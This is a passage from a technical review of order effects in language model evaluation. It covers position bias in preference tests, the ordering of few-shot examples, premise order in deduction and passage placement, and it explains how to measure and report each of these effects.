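Φ turns the difference in typical utility into a probability, which is 50% if the typical utilities are equal. If a model answers "A" in both orders, it picks each outcome once. Its average preference is then also 50%, so the fit treats the two outcomes as equally good.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that has no preference but must give a letter settles on one letter as a way of expressing indifference. They offer two main pieces of evidence. First, averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting comparisons left out of the fit. Second, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When the sum was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the sum was $1,000, it chose the car in both orders.

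The better predictions do not establish that the models were indifferent. The utility model has no term for order, so any effect of order must be fitted as preference or noise. Averaging removes that effect whether the model was indifferent, had a small preference that its position bias outweighed, or did not read the options. For example, a model that always answered "A" would average 50% on every pair, and giving every outcome the same utility would fit those averages perfectly. This objection does not show that the models were inattentive.

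The car example is more informative because it changes one option and tests whether the choice changes accordingly. But the changes are large. Improving one option slightly, such as by raising $3,000 to $3,100, would distinguish between three explanations.

| Explanation for "A" in both orders | One option slightly better | One option much better |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Chooses the better option in both orders | Chooses the better option in both orders |
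| Position bias outweighs a small preference | Can still answer "A" in both orders | Chooses the better option in both orders |
| Inattention | Still answers "A" in both orders | Still answers "A" in both orders |

GPT-4o's answers at $10,000 and $1,000 rule out complete inattention on this pair but fit both of the other explanations. The tester could look for the sums at which the choice changes. Suppose a model takes the money in both orders at $5,000 or more, takes the car in both orders at $2,000 or less, and between those sums its choice depends on the letter. That $3,000 range is too wide for exact indifference, though a range of $100 would be close to it.

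A wide range could also mean that the model has no ranking of the two options, which Mazeika and colleagues call a preferential gap. A person who cannot decide between two careers may remain undecided after one salary rises by $100, even though the rise is clearly an improvement. To check that the model recognises a $100 rise as an improvement, the tester should also ask it to choose between $3,000 and $3,100, again in both orders.

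### Evidence from larger preference tests

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether improving an option makes models choose it more often. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each. They had models compare each of the seven versions with the same 30 other statements, ten times in each order. As the statement improves, the share of comparisons it wins should never fall.

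Across 16 set-ups (models with or without reasoning), an average of 59.5% of these seven-step series passed, ranging from 10.1% for a model without chat training to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. They therefore usually identified the better version, but their choices did not always reflect the improvement when they compared the statement with something else.

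The pass mark is strict, since one changed answer out of 20 can make a series fail. Even so, 77.2% of series showed a statistically significant upward trend overall. The measure can also be too lenient. A model that always answers "A" wins exactly half of the comparisons at every step, so its share never falls and it always passes. Ajayi and colleagues combine the two orders, so their pass rates alone cannot rule this out. But they report that models usually chose the same statement nearly every time, which suggests that constant "A" answers were uncommon. Separate results for each order would show whether any model answered this way.

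The test results also complicate Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more coherent preferences. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the larger GPT-5.4, both without reasoning (54.1% against 41.3%) and with it (74.3% against 58.6%). Reasoning raised the pass rate of the smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, from 25.3% to 58.2%.

Some inconsistency in models' preferences does not come from the order of the options. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* describes contradictory choices by GPT-OSS 20B about whom a runaway car should hit. The model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Across seven open-weight models and four tasks, violations of a consistent ranking remained significant even when the wording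 and display order were fixed, so averaging over orders cannot remove them.

The paper also separates random choice from preference. With probability α the model picks at random, and otherwise it follows its scores θ:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j),$$

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If α is 0.2, no option can win more than 90% of the time, however much better it is. An indifferent model with α = 0 gives 50% on an even pair but can approach 100% when one option is much better. Lopsided pairs can therefore reveal inattention that an even pair hides. The formula covers random picks, not a constant "A", so the tester still needs a separate order term.

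Order seems to have the most influence on close choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that models chose the same letter in both orders mainly on pairs where neither outcome clearly won, and Ok and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. In Huang and Zhang's work on user challenges, a mildly worded opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often on stories where a model's own repeated answers had been divided. But for the models that changed most, about half of the total change came from stories where their earlier answers had all agreed. If order effects behave similarly, some will occur where the model is not indifferent.

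### Crossing display order with role

A preference test can measure the effects of order and role together by asking about each pair in four versions. For the supplier question, either supplier can come first and either can be the current one. The table shows how often four invented models choose X.

| Version | Indifferent, picks at random | Always takes the first | Always keeps the current | Mixed |
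|---|---|---|---|---|
| X first, X current | 50% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| X first, Y current | 50% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Y first, X current | 50% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Y first, Y current | 50% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% |

The first three models have the same average, so reporting only the average would make them all look indifferent. The tester should report two differences beside it:

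$$\text{order effect} = \text{mean}(X \text{ first}) - \text{mean}(Y \text{ first}),$$

$$\text{role effect} = \text{mean}(X \text{ current}) - \text{mean}(Y \text{ current}).$$

The mixed model chose X 65% of the time. It chose X 75% of the time when X came first and 55% when it didn't, an order effect of 20 points. It chose X 80% of the time when X was the current supplier and 50% when it wasn't, a role effect of 30 points. A full report would give the overall rate and both effects. It should also give the percentage for each of the four combinations of order and role, since a role effect of 30 points could be the average of 50 points in one order and 10 in the other.

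The role effect is a bias only if being the current supplier should make no difference, so the prompt should state that changing suppliers costs nothing. Two more versions that name no current supplier, one in each order, show what the model chooses when neither option has that advantage. Labels should vary independently, as in the eight cells described earlier.

Questions about action should vary which outcome follows if nobody acts, and whether "yes" means acting or not acting. Huang and Zhang similarly use both phrasings of their yes/no questions, each in both answer orders.

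The tester should calculate both effects for each pair of options before averaging over pairs. Otherwise, a model that favours the current supplier on half the pairs and the new one on the rest could show a role effect of zero.

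## The order of examples, premises and context

Most prompts contain other parts that the writer has to put in order, such as worked examples, a list of rules or a passage to read. Reordering them usually leaves the task unchanged but can change the model's answer. Trying every order is impractical when there are more than a few items.

### Worked examples

Developers often put a few solved examples before a question to show a model what to do. A prompt for classifying film reviews might contain four reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then the new review. In early models, whether this worked could depend on the order of the examples. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that reordering the same four examples could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%.

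One cause was recency bias, a tendency to repeat the answers nearest the end of the prompt. With three positive examples followed by one negative one, the model answered "Negative" for nearly 90% of the reviews, although half of them were positive. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues gave the model the same examples followed by "N/A" instead of a review. In one case, it rated "N/A" as positive with a probability of 61.8%. They then divided its probabilities for each actual review by those for "N/A", much as PriDe does with answer letters. This removes the preference, so a review that the model rates as 58% positive is classified as negative.

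*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that the correction raised accuracy but left large differences between orders. It also found that a good order for one model could be bad for another. One order scored 88.7% with a GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next smaller version. Across all 24 orders, the scores of a small and a large GPT-3 model had a rank correlation of only 0.05.

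Most bad orders made the model give one label far too often. Lu and colleagues therefore had each model write unlabelled test texts, and chose the order under which it spread its answers most evenly over the labels. This improved accuracy by 13% in relative terms, but the method would work poorly on a task in which one label really is much more common.

The effect seems smaller in newer models. In *Order Matters: Rethinking Prompt Construction in In-Context Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-5 nano with ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points across orders of the same examples and 2.3 points across different sets of examples. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.0 points implies a gap of about 8 points between the best and worst of 24 orders. Comparing this with Zhao and colleagues'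 39-point gap exaggerates the improvement, because theirs was a striking case rather than an average.

For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 points against 2.0). Some of this variation could come from randomness in the model's answers. Each order was scored on 500 questions, and if the answers to 100 of them were coin tosses, accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of 1 point even if the order never changed.

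*SMMILE* (2025) reports that recency bias persists in models that read images as well as text. It used 69 medical problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the question. A model that only repeats the last example's answer gets such a problem right whenever the matching example comes last.

### Premises in a deduction

Suppose a prompt contains three rules, a statement that a steel mill is on strike, and a question about whether the pump line will stop. The table shows the rules in two orders.

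| In the order of the proof | Shuffled |
|---|---|
| If the mill is on strike, Norcast gets no steel. | If Norcast ships no housings, the pump line stops. |
| If Norcast gets no steel, it ships no housings. | If the mill is on strike, Norcast gets no steel. |
| If Norcast ships no housings, the pump line stops. | If Norcast gets no steel, it ships no housings. |

The answer is "yes" in both cases. On the left, each rule supplies what the next one needs, so a model can apply them from top to bottom. On the right, the model has to go back to the top rule after using the other two.

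Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measured how far a list of rules departs from the order of the proof with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of rules in proof order} - \text{pairs in reverse order}}{\text{all pairs of rules}}.$$

The proof order has a τ of 1, and its reverse has a τ of −1. In the shuffled list above, one pair is in proof order and two are not, so τ is −1/3. The table shows how often each of three models produced a completely valid proof from 12 rules, with 200 problems in each order.

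| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

All three models did best when the rules were listed in proof order. They tended to use the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they often invented the missing fact. But GPT-4-turbo did worst at τ = 0.5, the reordering closest to the proof order, so distance from the proof order does not fully predict difficulty.

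Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 school mathematics problems, which lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 94.1% to 85.0%. In one problem, a man withdraws 50 banknotes, loses ten on the way home and then spends half of the rest. The rewritten version mentions the loss last, and a model subtracted the ten notes from the final total. The drop in accuracy is larger than an ordinary reordering would cause, because the researchers searched for an order that made a model fail. They excluded problems in which a new order would have changed the answer, as any test of this kind must.

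No single order is best for every model. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on inferences from one general and one specific premise, such as "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird". On one type of inference, putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises significantly reduced fallacies in most of the models.

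### Newer models and longer reasoning

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described lines of 4 to 1,024 people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked about the people at the two ends. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting them in the form "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The grammatical direction of each statement therefore affected accuracy much more than its position in the list.

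This is consistent with the earlier results on proof order, because both lists were in random order. The task also has a shortcut. The person at the front never stands behind anyone, so a model can answer the question from one statement about that person, without a chain of deductions.

GPT-5.4 was more consistent when it reasoned before answering. It gave the same answer to a problem and its reworded, reshuffled version 79.2% of the time without reasoning, 96.0% with low reasoning effort and 99.4% with high effort. On a separate set of problems with 2,048 people, agreement was only 67.0% even with high effort. Those prompts were longer but also differed in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

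A smaller reasoning model, QwQ 32B, was less robust. When *RiddleBench* (2025) shuffled the sentences of logic puzzles, the model's accuracy fell from 42.5% to 35.8% on family relationships and from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating plans. Some of the loss could come from sentences being harder to understand out of order, for example because a pronoun no longer follows the name it refers to.

### Training on shuffled premises

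Shuffling a problem's premises doesn't change the correct answer, so shuffled copies are easy to add to a training set. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three models on each of three logic datasets of about 1,000 problems, with and without one shuffled copy of every problem. The table shows average accuracy over the three datasets.

| Model | Original training: original test | Original training: shuffled test | With shuffled copies: original test | With shuffled copies: shuffled test |
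|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.9% | 52.9% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2% | 44.5% | 58.7% | 58.4% |

Training on the shuffled copies raised accuracy by 7 to 15 points, but not mainly by removing an order effect. Without them, the models scored at most 2 points lower on the shuffled test than on the original, and adding them raised accuracy on both tests by similar amounts. Longer training alone does not explain the gain either, since shuffling still helped when He and colleagues compared models after the same number of training steps. Perhaps varied orders make it harder for a model to memorise whole problems. Part of Mistral's large gain made up for a loss, because ordinary fine-tuning had left it slightly worse than no fine-tuning.

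They also compared random shuffling with ten narrower ranges of τ. Random shuffling did best in five of the six combinations of model and test order, and nearly best in the sixth. But it beat the next best range by at most 1.3 points, while neighbouring ranges differed by up to 18 points for no obvious reason. These jumps suggest that results vary a lot between training runs, so the comparison is weak evidence that random shuffling is better than every narrower range. Random shuffling is still a sensible default because it requires no knowledge of the proof.

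Adding more shuffled copies of each problem helped up to a point. On one dataset, accuracy on the original order rose from 77.3% with one shuffled copy per problem to 83.5% with three, then fell to 77.7% with five. Training on written solutions also requires keeping each step after the steps it depends on. Llama 3 scored up to 7.6 points lower when solution steps were shuffled without regard to these dependencies than when the shuffling preserved them.

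A model can answer consistently across orders even if its internal state differs between them. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models problems such as finding G(F(3)) from a shuffled list of values. For each order, she averaged a model's activations over 100 problems. She then compared the distance between these averages with the variation in activations between problems in the same order. The more accurate models separated the orders more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86 in three versions of the task. The weakest correlation was inconclusive after allowing for model size. These are only correlations, but they are a reason to judge consistency by a model's answers rather than its activations.

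### Passage, question and options

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 open models with up to nine billion parameters on four multiple-choice reading tests. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first, followed by the question and options, but 54.5% when the passage came last. Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger commercial model, scored 87.4% and 75.5% in the same two orders without reasoning.

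Their explanation is causal attention, the rule in most language models that a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The internal state h at position t is then a function of the text up to that point:

$$h_t = f(x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

The table shows which earlier parts of the prompt each part can draw on. The last column repeats the options after the passage.

| Part | Passage, question, options | Question, options, passage | Question, options, passage, options |
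|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | None | Question and options | Question and options |
| Question | Passage | None | None |
| Options | Passage and question | Question | First copy: question. Second copy: everything before it |
| Answer | Everything | Everything | Everything |

When the passage comes last, the model processes every option without any information from the passage, and it cannot later revise its internal states for those options. The answer position can draw on the whole prompt, but it has to compare the passage with the options in a single step. The open models did little better with the passage last than with no passage.

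Ok and Lee ruled out unfamiliarity with the layout as an alternative explanation, because showing the models five examples of it raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. They also ruled out forgetting of the options, because the models could repeat the options slightly more accurately when the passage came last.

The gap seems to come from left-to-right reading in general, whether or not the model uses attention. Dream, a diffusion model that can attend in both directions within a block of text, had almost no gap. FalconMamba, which reads strictly from left to right but does not use attention, had a gap of 18.5 points. BERT and similar models, which read in both directions, had no gap, but this is weaker evidence because they seem to have been close to guessing in either layout.

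When the passage came first, blocking the options from attending to it lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. That is 12 points below the accuracy with the passage last, where the options can't attend to the passage either, so the block must also have disrupted something else. Repeating the options after the passage is a more natural test of the explanation, and it recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 points lost by putting the passage last. Step-by-step reasoning halved the gap for the open models and reduced it from 11.8 points to 2.0 for Gemini.

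Causal attention does not explain why the gap was 22.4 points when the right answer was "A" but 9.9 when it was "D". Ok and Lee suggest that "D" benefits from being closest to the passage, but none of the four options can attend to the passage. A general preference for "D" when the passage is hard to use would produce the same pattern.

A user who does not know which part should come first can repeat the whole prompt, so every token in the second copy can attend to all of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that this helped in 47 of 70 tests and hurt in none, but made little difference when the models were reasoning. *PARTREP* (2026) notes that a full copy doubles the memory the model needs for the prompt and quadruples the computation for attention, and proposes repeating only selected tokens.

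### Sampling from many orders

A set of n items has n! orders, which is about 479 million for 12 rules. Rotation, the usual remedy for answer options, is not enough for premises because it keeps most rules after the same neighbour. A random sample of orders also includes thoroughly shuffled lists.

The tester should report the spread of the scores as well as their mean. If a model's accuracy in m sampled orders is a₁ to aₘ, with mean ā, the standard deviation is

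$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(a_j-\bar{a})^2}.$$

Suppose a model scores 78%, 82%, 75%, 80% and 85% with five orders of the same examples. The mean is 80% and the standard deviation, s, is 3.8 points. A developer who tried only the last order would report 85%, and might wrongly prefer this model to one that scores 82% in every order. If repeated runs with a single order have a standard deviation of 2 points, some of the spread is due to randomness, and order accounts for about √(3.8² − 2²), or 3.2 points. The gap between the best and worst scores is easier to understand than s, but it tends to grow with the number of orders, so it is hard to interpret without that number.

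*Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning* (2025) has a good design for small sets. It uses three examples per prompt and shows the distribution of scores over all six orders. Tao's design is practical for longer lists. She drew 49 random orders, added the original one, and used the same 50 for every problem. This makes it possible to compare the orders themselves, whereas a fresh random order for each question would give only the mean.

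The tester should fix the order only if it will also be fixed in use. A company whose software always puts the passage before the question can test that layout alone, since its users will never see another. But if a search engine supplies the passages, or customers write out the facts themselves, the tester should sample from the orders likely to occur.

A developer who controls the order can also search for a good one. Li and colleagues scored different orders on a separate set of labelled questions and kept the best. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best of 128, and about 250 questions were enough to choose between them. The developer then has to test the chosen order on new questions, because its score in the search is partly due to chance. The developer also has to repeat the search for each task, since the best order for one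 set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another. Lu and colleagues' results suggest repeating it whenever the model changes, too.
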